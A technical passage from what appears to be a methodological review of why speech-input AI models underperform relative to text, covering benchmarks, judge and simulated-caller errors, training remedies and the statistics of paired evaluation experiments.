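Adding fillers such as "um" to the original questions lowered accuracy, but removing them from the casual versions didn't help, so something else about casual speech must be enough to cause the loss. Hu and colleagues point to its sentence structure. The casual versions averaged 18 commas and less than one full stop, so the facts of a problem ran together in one long sentence.

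They also examined 20 maths questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right in the original wording and wrong in the casual one. None of the failures was an arithmetic slip. In 11 cases, the model misapplied or dropped a fact. One question says that a DVD lasts for 1,000 plays and that two DVDs have had 356 and 135. From the original wording, the model correctly worked out how many plays remain:

(1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

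From the casual wording, it applied a single limit to both DVDs:

1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

If the question had been spoken, an evaluator who saw the answer 509 might have suspected that the model had misheard a word. In five other cases, the model calculated the right quantities but answered with the wrong one. In three more, the rewriting had changed the question's meaning, so the test caused those failures.

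None of the 20 failures involved the answer's format either. However, the format instructions kept their original wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would overlook "in capital letters" in the middle of a rambling sentence. It is also weak evidence about the strongest current models. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering barely reduced the loss from casual wording on the maths questions (from 6.4 to 5.5 points), but that test covered only one small model and 164 questions.

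Some dictation software tidies a transcript before passing it on, which can do more harm than the casual wording. When a language model compressed the casual versions into concise questions, accuracy on school maths was 26.3 points lower than with the original wording. A judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions across the six tests kept the same meaning. The average relative loss in accuracy was 14.9% for those questions and 24.1% for all the compressed questions. A rewrite that changes the meaning counts as a mishearing, even if the recogniser transcribed every word correctly.

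Wording contributes to the text-audio gap only if the spoken and written requests are worded differently, so it can't explain a gap when a synthetic voice reads the written prompt word for word. If a person improvises the request, the evaluator can remove the effect of wording by using a verbatim transcript, including hesitations, as the written version.

### Corrections and long conversations

The voice editing tasks in Gosai and colleagues' *Audio MultiChallenge* test how models handle a speaker's changes of mind. Its instruction retention tasks test whether a model keeps following an instruction from earlier in the conversation. Some of these instructions are conditional, such as a change of format that applies only after the user says a certain phrase. A reply passes only if it meets every criterion written for that conversation.

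Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the test, passed about two thirds of the instruction-retention tasks and half of the voice-editing tasks. GPT Realtime passed 27% and 22% of them when it replied in text. These rates are lower than we would expect in ordinary use, because the contributors kept each conversation going until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed.

If a user changes an order from four yuccas to six and the model writes "four", it may have missed the correction, or heard it but kept the first number. Gosai and colleagues compared how often models got corrected and unchanged details right. Some of the stronger models did about equally well on both, so their main difficulty may be combining all the details in one reply rather than understanding corrections.

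Three Gemini models also received Whisper transcripts instead of the recordings. This comparison used the 385 conversations that don't depend on background sounds or interruptions.

| Conversations passed | Audio | Whisper transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 41.6% | 45.7% |

Transcripts helped only the weakest of the three, and all three still failed at least half of the conversations. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the conversations themselves. However, Whisper's errors must have caused some of the failures from text, and only reference transcripts would show how many. Gosai and colleagues also don't break this comparison down by task type, so it doesn't show whether corrections are harder to follow in speech than in writing.

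In another comparison, a synthetic voice read Whisper's transcripts aloud. The models' pass rate on voice editing rose from 30.2% to 33.7% when they replied in text, but fell from 14.9% to 12.9% when they replied in speech. The synthetic recordings were slower and more regular and lacked some of the original hesitations, so both the sound and the wording changed.

Longer recordings made some tasks harder. The share of replies consistent with the model's earlier replies fell from 33.3% after up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% after three to five minutes. Instruction retention did not get worse with length, probably because every model receives the same conversation history, in which the assistant's earlier replies appear as text and already follow the user's instruction.

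A model that never heard the instruction could therefore pass by imitating those replies, which raises g, the chance of passing after a mishearing. In a real conversation, a model that missed the instruction at the start would have only its own wrong replies to imitate, so instruction retention could be much worse than in the test.

### Less time to think

Live conversation adds interruptions and pressure to answer quickly. In *τ-Voice*, interruptions caused agents to fail more tasks than noise did. A text model can try several approaches and correct itself before it shows an answer, but a voice model that has to start talking almost at once can't take back what it has already said. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* proposes this as the main reason voice systems reason poorly.

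The benchmark has 2,931 questions from five existing tests, adapted for speech and read by synthetic voices. The table shows OpenAI's models and LiveAnswer, a pipeline that the researchers built around GPT-5.

| | First response | Competition maths | Graduate science | Facts | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 2.7 s | 6.1% | 13.0% | 27.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o (text) | 1.0 s | 10.4% | 21.7% | 37.5% | 16.5% |
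| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 4.5 s | 74.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| LiveAnswer (voice) | 10.5 s | 59.1% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% |

In the headline comparison, GPT-5 scored 68.7 points higher than GPT-realtime on maths. GPT-4o, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored only 4.3 points higher than GPT-realtime, so most of the 68.7-point gap reflects GPT-5's advantage over older models rather than the effect of text input. The two text models could also search the web, while GPT-realtime could not.

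LiveAnswer gives better evidence that reasoning matters. ASR software transcribes the question, GPT-5 reasons through it, and a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, turns the reasoning into a spoken answer. The system scored 53 points higher than GPT-realtime on maths, so it must have recognized most of the spoken problems well enough to solve them. The result doesn't show that GPT-realtime recognized them equally well. The maths questions take 44 seconds to read aloud on average, and one misheard number can make the answer wrong, but the researchers did not measure how accurately the voice models recognized the questions.

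LiveAnswer scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 on maths. The researchers attribute most of this gap to the model that narrates the answer, although transcription errors could also contribute. Narration was clearly a problem on a test that requires exact wording from a long written document, where LiveAnswer scored 0.2% and GPT-5 scored 80.8%.

The researchers also tested whether giving a speech model more time would help. Audio Flamingo 3's thinking mode increased its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that extra time alone doesn't close the gap. However, the model got every maths problem wrong in both modes, so the questions were probably too hard to show any benefit. The researchers describe their study as diagnostic rather than causal because commercial systems differ in too many ways to isolate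 the effect of voice.

The scores date from September 2025, and some newer products, including GPT-Live, pass the reasoning to a separate backend. Evaluators should record how much reasoning each system does, because a voice model that answers immediately and a text model that reasons for half a minute would differ in score even if both received the same text.

### Similar inside, different answers

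The substitution test avoids some of these problems by giving one model the same words as speech and as text. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Omni's internal processing to find where it begins to differ between the two.

In each layer, the model has a vector for every piece of the question. Speech produces more vectors than text, so Hsu and colleagues first matched the vectors from the recording to the written words. They then calculated how similar each word's vector was to every other word's, once for the spoken question and once for the written one. A measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two resulting tables:

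CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

K is the table for speech and L is the table for text, each adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. The fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the overall size of the tables. A CKA of 1 means that the words relate to one another in the same way in speech and text, and 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

CKA was low in the early layers and rose in the middle ones. Yet the model still answered many questions correctly only from text. Hsu and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly each layer favored the right answer:

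margin = probability of the right answer − probability of the best wrong answer

On the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only from text, the margin in the last six layers was 0.135 higher for text than for speech. On the 107 that it answered correctly only from speech, the margin was 0.230 higher for speech. The paper concludes that a model can represent speech and text similarly without giving the same answer to both.

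The conclusion is reasonable, but the margins are weak evidence for it. Hsu and colleagues sorted the questions by which form had produced the right answer, so we would expect that form to give the right answer a larger margin near the end. They acknowledge that their analysis shows where the difference is but doesn't explain it.

A high CKA also doesn't prove that the model recognized every word. If "without" became "with", most of the relations among the other words, and most of the score, would stay the same. Hsu and colleagues ran a check that used one vector per question and paired recordings with the texts of different questions of the same type. On the reasoning questions, the rise in CKA from the early to the middle layers for these mismatched pairs was within 0.01 of the rise for the correct pairs. This version of CKA may mostly detect the type of question.

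Other results suggest that many of the failures did not come from unclear speech. In the first comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 178 questions correctly from text but not from speech. Whisper transcribed 123 of these correctly, so those 123 recordings were clear enough for a good recogniser, though Qwen2.5-Omni may still have misheard some of them.

Some answers also changed when Hsu and colleagues played the recordings 1.2 times faster at the same pitch. Of 1,000 answers, 151 went from wrong to right and 129 from right to wrong. Speeding up a recording doesn't change its words, so a single wrong answer to a recording is poor evidence that the model can't recognize its words.

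One possible cause is how the model distributes its attention, the weighting that determines how much it draws on each part of its input. On a set of knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's last layers typically spread most of their attention over 3.7 times as many tokens for speech as for text. Concentrating that attention on fewer tokens made the model favor one answer more strongly, but the experiment could not establish that it favored the right answer more often.

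The explanation may differ between models. Qwen2-Audio showed no clear rise in CKA between speech and text in its middle layers, and it scored 43 points lower on the knowledge questions when they were spoken than when they were written. Its problems seem to begin earlier, before its representations of speech and text become similar.

### What training can fix

If better reasoning narrows the gap between text and audio performance while the audio processing stays the same, mishearing can't explain the whole gap. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* reports such evidence for a version of Phi-4-multimodal with about seven billion parameters, using scores averaged over two multiple-choice tests from *VoiceBench*.

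| | Spoken questions | Written questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2% | 78.1% | 14.9 |
| Asked to reason step by step | 70.1% | 78.5% | 8.4 |
| Trained on written questions only | 76.9% | 83.8% | 6.9 |
| Trained on both (TARS) | 79.6% | 83.6% | 4.0 |

Asking the model to reason step by step narrowed the gap by more than 6 points without any training. Reinforcement learning on written questions, without any speech, narrowed it by 8 points. Some of the improvement may have come from the model passing more often despite mishearing, because better reasoning may have helped it guess the misheard words from context.

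The full method, TARS, trains on both spoken and written questions. It rewards an answer to a spoken question for being correct and for resembling a correct answer to the written version, both in meaning and in the model's internal vectors. The encoder and connector stayed frozen. The model's WER on audiobook recordings was 4.16% before training and 4.20% after, so the researchers conclude that the gains came mainly from better reasoning.

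TARS reportedly recovered just over 100% of the backbone's text performance, meaning the trained speech model scored slightly higher on spoken questions than Phi-4-7B, the text model it was built on, did on written ones. But the trained model still scored 4 points higher on written questions than on spoken ones. On a set of real recorded questions in various accents, training raised its spoken and written scores by about 2.5 points each, leaving the gap unchanged at 2.4 points. These questions were open-ended and mostly tested knowledge, so the training may have had less to fix.

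*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* introduces TextPro-SLM, a model that transcribes speech and gives its backbone ordinary text tokens, along with one vector that summarizes how the speaker sounded. The researchers compared each model's score on spoken questions with its original backbone's score on the same questions as text. On common benchmarks, the average gap was 0.7 points for TextPro-SLM and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which has the same backbone. On maths problems, the gap was 5.0 points for TextPro-SLM and 19.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

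The results support the paper's conclusion that the main bottleneck is on the input side, but "input side" covers two problems. Text tokens may give the backbone more accurate words, and they also present those words in the form it learned to reason with. Additional training also accounts for some of the improvement. When the original backbone read the same encoder's transcripts without that training, the average gap was 3.6 points.

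TARS improved how the language model handles its input, while TextPro-SLM gave the language model input it could already handle. Both approaches can work if the loss occurs where the input enters the language model.

### Is the remaining loss imperfect hearing after all?

TARS tentatively attributes the remaining 4 points to imperfect speech representations and noise in the connector. For example, the vectors that reach the backbone for "without" might not fully rule out "with". The model could still transcribe the word correctly, because it only has to choose the more likely option, but the ambiguity could lead to a wrong answer when the model has to rely on the word through several steps of reasoning. This would count as a mishearing even though the transcripts looked perfect, because part of the content was lost before the model acted on it.

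This explanation also fits the larger gap on reasoning tasks, where an unclear number or name can cause errors in every later step. It accounts less well for the improvement from training on written questions alone, since that training gave the model no practice with audio.

An evaluator could test the explanation by keeping the recording the same and varying a written question about it. Suppose a model correctly answers simple questions about every fact in the recording but fails a harder question that it can answer from the transcript. Mishearing would then be an unlikely cause, especially if the model gave the same answers when retested.

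For a more direct test, an evaluator could replace the vectors for one decisive word in the spoken request with those from the written version. If this often corrected the answer, and replacing the vectors for other words did not, the model had probably lost information about that word. If the answer improved only when the evaluator replaced the vectors for the whole request, the form of the input would be the more likely problem.

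Neither test would show why a model came to handle speech less well. Hsu and colleagues note that its speech training may have contained fewer problems that require reasoning. To check this, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on speech and text with the same mix of tasks.

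## Can the test or its judge introduce the error?

A model can hear a request correctly, carry it out and still fail the test. The synthetic voice may have said something different from the text used for scoring. A simulated caller may hang up too soon, or a speech recogniser may mistranscribe a correct spoken reply before a program checks it. An evaluator who overlooks these faults will count them as mishearings or failures to follow instructions by the model.

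### Requests that change when a voice reads them

Some written requests have no obvious spoken form. A speech synthesizer has to turn a table into a list and may skip a symbol in a web address. If it leaves the underscore out of a caller's email address, an agent that recognizes every spoken word correctly will still write down the wrong address.

People can catch such faults by listening, as Chen and colleagues did for *VoiceBench*, but larger tests usually need an automatic check. *SOVA-Bench* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe its synthetic questions and kept only the recordings with accurate transcripts. This removes garbled recordings, but also clear ones that Whisper transcribed wrongly. The pipeline in the paper's comparison uses the same recogniser, so it is never tested on the questions that Whisper got badly wrong, an advantage that speech models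 with unrelated encoders don't have.

The pipeline answered 59.0% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for the best speech model. The filter probably explains little of that gap, because the pipeline's text model was GPT-4o-mini and the speech models had smaller or weaker backbones. The filter could change the ranking if the scores were closer. Evaluators can avoid the problem by filtering with a recogniser that none of the tested systems uses.

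For *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli and colleagues used a judge that listens to the simulated caller, transcribes each turn and compares the transcript with the intended text. They prompted it to transcribe from the audio alone, presumably because a judge given the intended words may transcribe those instead of what the caller said. The researchers rerun a call if the caller gets a name, code or similar detail wrong, or makes another error that stops the conversation from making sense. This rule suits flight bookings, but a test of whether models follow constraints would need a stricter one, because a caller who says "with" instead of "without" can still have a sensible conversation.

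### Callers who leave the script

The caller in *EVA-Bench* is a language model with a goal and instructions for each choice it might face. For example, it might be told to accept an earlier flight only if the extra cost is under $200. A program compares the final database with the single correct result. If the caller wrongly accepts a flight that costs $250 more and the agent books it, the database doesn't match and the agent fails, even though it did what the caller asked.

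A second judge therefore looks for caller behavior that could have spoiled the result. Across four systems, 12.0% of trials needed a rerun because of the caller. Faulty speech caused less than 4% of these reruns, or fewer than one trial in 200, and the caller's behavior caused nearly all the rest. The table shows what the judge found in 714 flagged trials, 42.4% of which had more than one fault.

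| Caller's fault | Share of flagged trials |
|---|---|
| Ended the call too soon | 63.9% |
| Made a choice against its instructions | 52.9% |
| Left out information the agent needed | 28.6% |
| Made extra requests that changed the database | 1.3% |

Without the reruns, the caller could have added up to 12 points to the agents' failure rates, more than the 10 points that pipelines lost with a French-accented caller.

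Reruns could themselves bias the results if they discarded calls in which a bad agent had driven the caller to hang up. The judge's instructions are meant to prevent this. For example, if an agent says it is submitting a request but never does, the caller may end the call without being faulted, and the failure still counts against the agent. Because of this caution, some of the caller's mistakes probably remain in the results as agent failures.

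Seven people also reviewed 50 airline calls and found no fault with the caller's realism, voice or pursuit of its goal. If 12% of calls contained caller errors, the chance of finding none in 50 would be about 0.2%. The reviewers may have seen only calls that had already passed the automatic checks, or applied looser standards.

The simulated caller uses ElevenLabs' Scribe to transcribe the agent's speech and GPT-5.1 to decide what to say. If Scribe transcribes a price of $250 as $150, GPT-5.1 may accept the flight because the transcribed price fits its instructions. The judge would record a choice against the caller's instructions, although the cause was a transcription error. Some of the 52.9% in the table may be cases like this. The rerun keeps the caller's error from affecting the agent's score, whatever the cause, but the wrong label can mislead anyone trying to improve the caller.

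*VAmoS Bench* also uses a simulated caller but describes no comparable check of its behavior. It counts 57 of its 3,300 calls as failures because they produced no verdict, and none of the 57 contains speech from the caller. One all-NVIDIA pipeline lost 33 of its 300 calls because its synthetic voice failed to start. It completed 43.0% of all calls and about 48% of those it answered. The lower figure is the right one for a company choosing a phone system, but the five-point difference does not measure how well the pipeline recognizes speech or follows instructions.

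### Spoken replies that a recogniser writes down

When evaluators transcribe a spoken reply before they check it, the verdict on some constraints depends on the recogniser's writing style.

| Requirement | Can a listener check it? | What transcription can do |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | No | The recogniser decides which letters are capitals |
| No commas | No | Every reply passes if the recogniser omits punctuation |
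| Three bullet points | Only the number of items | The bullets disappear |
| At least 100 words | Yes | The count changes if "twenty two" becomes "22" |
| No mention of bananas | Yes | One wrong word can reverse the verdict |

A test of spoken replies should leave out requirements that a listener can't check by ear. The other requirements remain usable, but their scores include the speech recogniser's errors.

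When a model produces text and speech together, its spoken reply can differ from its written one. Hou and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the WER of each model's spoken reply against its written reply. The WER ranged from 4.7% for LLaMA-Omni to 25.9% for Mini-Omni2, whose speech often broke off early. If Mini-Omni2 were asked for at least 100 words and wrote 120 but spoke only 90, it would fail the test. A listener would also count this as a failure, even though the underlying language model had met the requirement in writing.

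No published study appears to report how often transcribing a reply changes its instruction-following verdict. This would be fairly easy to measure with models that produce both a written and a spoken reply. An evaluator could run the same scoring program on the written reply and on a transcript of the spoken one. Where the verdicts differ, people could listen to the spoken reply to determine whether the error was in the speech or in the transcript.

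*EVA-Bench* avoids part of the problem by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the audio of the agent's replies. This can catch errors that the agent's own text doesn't show. One pipeline's synthetic voice repeatedly pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX", and GPT-Realtime-1.5 read out a ten-digit number with one digit missing.

The listening judge checks pipelines and speech-to-speech models differently. For a pipeline, it compares every turn with the text sent to the synthetic voice. A speech-to-speech model has no such text, so the judge checks only names, codes, amounts and similar details that came from the caller or the database. A wrong word outside those details can therefore count against a pipeline but not against a speech-to-speech model.

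The pass mark also affects the comparison. To pass for accuracy, an agent must complete the task, stay faithful to its instructions and information, and speak correctly in at least 95% of the rated turns, so one bad turn in ten is enough to fail. Pipelines passed 30.5% of trials and speech-to-speech models 30.9%, but with a pass mark of 80%, the figures would be 35.5% and 31.0%. The apparent tie therefore depends on how heavily the evaluator penalizes an occasional mispronunciation.

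When Bogavelli and colleagues checked a sample of these judgments, they found a few correct turns that the judge had marked wrong. Most were near interruptions, where the software had combined the two speakers' logs incorrectly, so the judge had compared the audio with the wrong text.

### Who is responsible for a mishearing?

The faithfulness judge in *EVA-Bench* evaluates a pipeline's text model against the transcript it read, and a speech model against what the caller meant to say. If the caller's name is Kin but the transcript says "Kim", the judge should accept "Kim" as the name the caller gave the pipeline. The same mishearing counts against a speech model unless it asked the caller to confirm or clarify.

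Faithfulness is rated 3 for no problem, 2 for a minor problem and 1 for a serious one. A rating of 2 is enough to pass. The table applies the rules to an agent that hears "Kim" and has no sign that the name is wrong.

| What the agent does | Pipeline | Speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the caller to confirm the name, then uses the right one | 3 | 3 |
| Searches for "Kim", then quickly corrects itself | 3 | 2 |
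| Saves "Kim" in the database | 3 | 1 |

The pipeline still has to take some care. If a search fails, its text model should allow for an error in the transcript. If the transcript contains two versions of the name and the model saves one without asking, it gets a 1, even if it happened to choose the version the caller gave last.

The argument for treating the systems differently is that a text model can't correct a plausible error because it can't notice it. Lowering its score for using "Kim" would suggest that it ignores what callers say, when the recogniser is the part that needs replacing. It would also be unfair for the judge to hold a speech model to another recogniser's transcript, because the model never received it.

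But a caller whose name is wrong in the database has the same problem with either system. The two scores are also hard to compare because a pipeline's faithfulness is close to f in the earlier formula (the chance of following a request once heard), while a speech model's also depends on h (the chance of hearing the request correctly).

Suppose a pipeline and a speech model both have Model A's rates, hearing 85% of requests correctly and following 90% of those. The pipeline would score about 90% if it follows misheard requests as reliably as those it hears correctly. The speech model would score 78%. The rules alone would produce this 12-point difference, although asking callers to confirm what they said would reduce it.

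The effect on the overall accuracy score is smaller. An agent of any type that leaves "Kim" in the database fails the task, and so fails on accuracy. The unequal rules change the accuracy result only if the agent mishears but still ends with the right database, for example by saving the wrong name and correcting it later. A comparison of overall accuracy is therefore fairer than a comparison of faithfulness alone.

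Another rule favors speech-to-speech models. The judge sees only transcripts of their replies, so it is instructed to overlook small discrepancies, such as a wrong character in a long code, unless other evidence shows that the model had the wrong value. But if a pipeline's text model writes the wrong code in its reply, the judge can count the error directly against the pipeline's faithfulness. The listening judge is supposed to catch the discrepancies that this judge overlooks.

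The three speech-to-speech models averaged 0.24 for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seven pipelines averaged 0.48. It's hard to say how much of this gap comes from the rules. Gemini-3-Flash offers a partial test because it appears in two systems. In one it receives Scribe's transcripts, and in the other it receives the audio directly while a separate voice reads out its replies. Its faithfulness was 0.457 with transcripts and 0.443 with audio, which suggests the rules made little difference.

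That agreement is less reassuring when the scores are split by type of call. With transcripts, the model scored 0.19 higher on airline calls but 0.06 lower on human-resources calls and 0.09 lower on IT calls, so the differences mostly cancelled out. The version with transcripts also used minimal reasoning, while the other used the default setting. Scribe got nearly all names and codes right, so there were few mishearings for the pipeline rule to excuse. The rules could matter more for a pipeline with a weaker recogniser.

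Unfinished calls also distort the comparison. The most common cause of low faithfulness was breaking company policy, for instance by changing a record without the caller's permission. The judge found violations in 78% of calls with speech-to-speech models and 53% with pipelines, but an agent that goes silent halfway through a call has fewer chances to break a rule. The pipeline with Haiku-4.5 often went silent, and it had violations in 48% of all its calls but 63% of the calls it finished.

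The logs for each pipeline contain both what the caller meant to say and what the recogniser wrote, so Bogavelli and colleagues could judge the same calls again against the caller's intended words. The change in each pipeline's score would show how much the rule had helped it.

### How often is the judge wrong?

A judge can misapply even fair rules. Bogavelli and colleagues compared their judges with two language specialists on 63 conversations per measure. For faithfulness, agreement (kappa) was 0.84 between the judge and the specialists and 0.74 between the two specialists. However, the specialists saw the assessments of three candidate judges before giving their own ratings, because they had trouble finding subtle errors in long conversations unaided. Seeing those assessments may have brought their ratings closer to the judge's.

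The check of the listening judge is cleaner because the specialists worked only from the audio and the intended text. Kappa was 0.78 between the specialists and the judge, and 0.75 among the specialists themselves. High agreement shows that a judge applies its rules much as people would, but the rules could still be unfair to some types of system.

*INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether six models that can listen and talk at the same time follow instructions about when to speak. An instruction might tell a model to stay silent until the user finishes, or to say a brief "mm-hmm" when the user pauses. A speech recogniser transcribes both sides and records when each word was spoken, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges from the timed transcript whether the model followed the instruction.

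The judge agreed with human annotators on 160 of 180 cases, or 88.9%.

| | Judge: followed | Judge: not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **People: followed** | 51 | 13 |
| **People: not followed** | 7 | 109 |

Tang and colleagues link most of the 20 errors to faulty transcripts and misread instructions, but they don't say how many had each cause. The judge rejected 13 of the 64 replies that people accepted, so a correct reply had about a one-in-five chance of failing. The judge also accepted some replies that people rejected, which partly offset the effect on the overall pass rate. It passed 32% of the sample, and people passed 36%.

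An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct a score for them:

corrected pass rate = (measured pass rate − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of truly correct replies that the judge passes, and b is the share of truly wrong replies that it passes. In the full sample, a is 51/64 and b is 7/116. Gemini Live had the highest score in the test, 64.4%, and correcting for these error rates would raise it to about 79%.

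But the judge's error rates varied by model. It was least accurate on Gemini, with 24 of 30 judgments correct and three errors in each direction. Using only those 30 cases, a is 16/19, b is 3/11 and the corrected score is about 65%. Thirty cases are too few for a precise correction, but they show that the average error rates may be wrong for a particular model, so it is worth checking the judge separately on the top-ranked model.

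A judge can correctly find that a model did what it was told, even if the model would have done the same without the instruction. Tang and colleagues tested for this by running the same conversations without the instruction and judging them as if the model had received it. Fun-Audio-Chat kept talking when the user said something like "mm-hmm" 94.2% of the time, whether or not it had been told to. Gemini's rate of giving brief acknowledgments at the right moments rose from 7.5% without the instruction to 50.0% with it, which is much better evidence that it heard and followed the instruction.

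Some of Gemini's remaining failures may come from the test's answer key. A language model chose the moments that the key counts as correct for these acknowledgments. When people listened to the same conversations and followed the same instructions, their choices matched the key in only 63.7% of these cases, compared with 89.6% across the whole test.

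## How could one experiment separate the causes?

Tests with written instructions, substitution tests and matched pipelines each leave more than one possible explanation for a failure. An evaluator can learn more by giving one model the same requests in four forms, changing one thing at a time. No published study of spoken requests appears to have done this, so the scores in the example below are made up.

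### Four versions of the same 500 requests

The evaluator starts with 500 written requests whose constraints a program can check. People read each request and then ask for the same thing aloud in their own words. Someone types up what they said, including the hesitations, and confirms that every constraint is still there. The model transcribes each recording in a separate conversation, and the evaluator gives the model the uncorrected transcript as text.

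| What the model receives | Requests passed | Score | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original written request | 450 | 90% | |
| Exact text of the spoken request | 430 | 86% | 4 points (wording) |
| The model's own transcript | 400 | 80% | 6 points (hearing) |
| The recording | 370 | 74% | 6 points (remaining loss) |

The 16-point gap between the written requests and the recordings is the sum of the three steps:

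90 − 74 = (90 − 86) + (86 − 80) + (80 − 74)

Each request should use the same model settings and system instructions, and start a new conversation so that the model can't reuse an earlier answer. The model should reply in text, because spoken replies could add errors of their own.

The closest precedent is the three-way comparison by Lau and colleagues, who used pictures of text instead of recordings. Their results also show why the requests must be hard enough to reveal a loss. Three newer models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash, scored about 96% or 97% on mathematics problems given as text, and lost 2.5 points on average when they read the problems from pictures. On graduate-level science questions, they lost 7.5 points.

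The remaining 6 points have several possible causes. The model may recognize the words but reason less well with them when they arrive as audio, the possibility Hsu and colleagues investigated. It may also transcribe a word correctly but mishear it when answering, or reason for less time when given audio. The 6 points are a net loss, because a recording sometimes helps. For example, the speaker's emphasis can make a correction clearer than it is in a transcript.

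A fifth condition, in which the evaluator gives the model both the recording and an exact transcript, could narrow this down. A score near 86% would mean that the model can ignore the audio when it has the words. If the score stayed well below 86%, the presence of audio would be part of the problem.

### Could chance explain the remaining loss?

The model answered the same 500 requests from its own transcripts and from the recordings, so the evaluator can compare the results request by request.

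| | Passed from recording | Failed from recording |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed from own transcript** | 350 | 50 |
| **Failed from own transcript** | 20 | 80 |

The results differ on 70 requests. If the two forms were equally easy, about 35 of them would fall on each side. McNemar's statistic is

χ² = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 ≈ 12.9

Chance alone would produce a value this large about three times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 2.8 to 9.2 points. If the evaluator treated the two scores as results from separate sets of requests, the interval would be wider, from 0.8 to 11.2 points.

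The experiment tests three steps, and each test could produce a significant result by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. The p-value for the remaining loss is well below 0.05/3, the strictest limit.

When few results change, the evaluator should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which a confidence interval from resampling excluded zero but the exact p-value was 0.0625. Five changed results, all in the same direction, would give that p-value.

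### How many requests and how many runs?

The number of requests depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how often a request's result changes between the two forms. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that reduces to the following for pass-or-fail scores:

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and d is the share of requests with different results. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the example, d is 70/500, or 14%.

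| Difference to detect | Requests needed if 14% of results change |
|---|---|
| 6 points | about 300 |
| 4 points | about 680 |
| 3 points | about 1,210 |
| 2 points | about 2,740 |

So 500 requests are enough to detect the 6-point losses, but they would reliably detect the 4-point effect of wording only if no more than about 10% of the results changed. A small pilot can estimate d, the share of results that change. Allowing for three comparisons raises the number of requests needed to detect a 6-point loss from about 300 to about 400.

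Many sample-size calculators assume two separate groups. Kotawala warns that some people multiply the output by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results, which gives about half the correct number with several common calculators. In one of Kotawala's examples, this adjustment gives 515 requests instead of the correct 1,028.

An evaluator also can't tell from a single run which requests failed because of the audio. Suppose the evaluator plays the same 500 recordings again, and 20 requests change from pass to fail and another 20 from fail to pass. Chance could then explain all 20 requests that the model passed only from the recording, and 20 of the 50 that it passed only from the transcript. The net loss of 30 requests would still need an explanation.

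Repeating each condition, say five times, reduces this noise. The model should make a new transcript for each run, because otherwise one bad transcript would affect all five answers. The evaluator then averages the five results for each request and compares those averages between conditions. McNemar's test no longer applies, because a request can now pass four times out of five, but the evaluator can use a paired interval based on the 500 per-request differences. Treating the 2,500 answers as 2,500 separate requests would make the result look more certain than it is.

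When a model's answers vary between runs, asking each question several times can let a test detect smaller differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented example with 198 questions, in which collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Extra runs eventually stop helping because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

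Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behavior, and can make a request that the model passes 60% of the time look like one it always passes.

### Requests that share a template or a voice

The calculations so far treat the 500 requests as independent. If they came from 50 templates with ten requests each, a model that had trouble with one template would probably fail several of its requests. A common approximation for how much this inflates the variance is

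1 + (requests per template − 1) × correlation within a template

With a correlation of 0.1, the result is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The interval for the remaining loss would widen from 2.8–9.2 points to about 1.5–10.5.

The effect can be larger. For a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Kotawala examined the gaps between nine pairs of neighboring models on a leaderboard. Four were too small for the test to detect reliably when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and six were after allowing for shared subjects.

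The simplest remedy is to resample whole templates when calculating the interval. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests the language models inside pipelines, does something similar. Ten scenarios share each set of agent instructions, so it resamples the agents first and then the scenarios within each agent.

Recordings are also grouped by speaker. If one speaker with a strong accent recorded all the requests that contain numbers, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the accent or the numbers caused the errors. Each speaker should therefore record requests from many templates. The analysis can then resample speakers and templates together, much as *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) resampled scenarios and human volunteers. But six speakers are too few to support precise conclusions about speakers in general, however many recordings they make.

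### Scoring each answer twice

The four scores show how much mishearing lowers performance on average. To diagnose a particular failure, the evaluator can score the answer against both the request the speaker meant and the request the model heard. If the model's transcript contains "with bananas", the reply APPLE, PEAR, BANANA fails the request as meant but passes it as heard, which shows that the model's instruction following worked.

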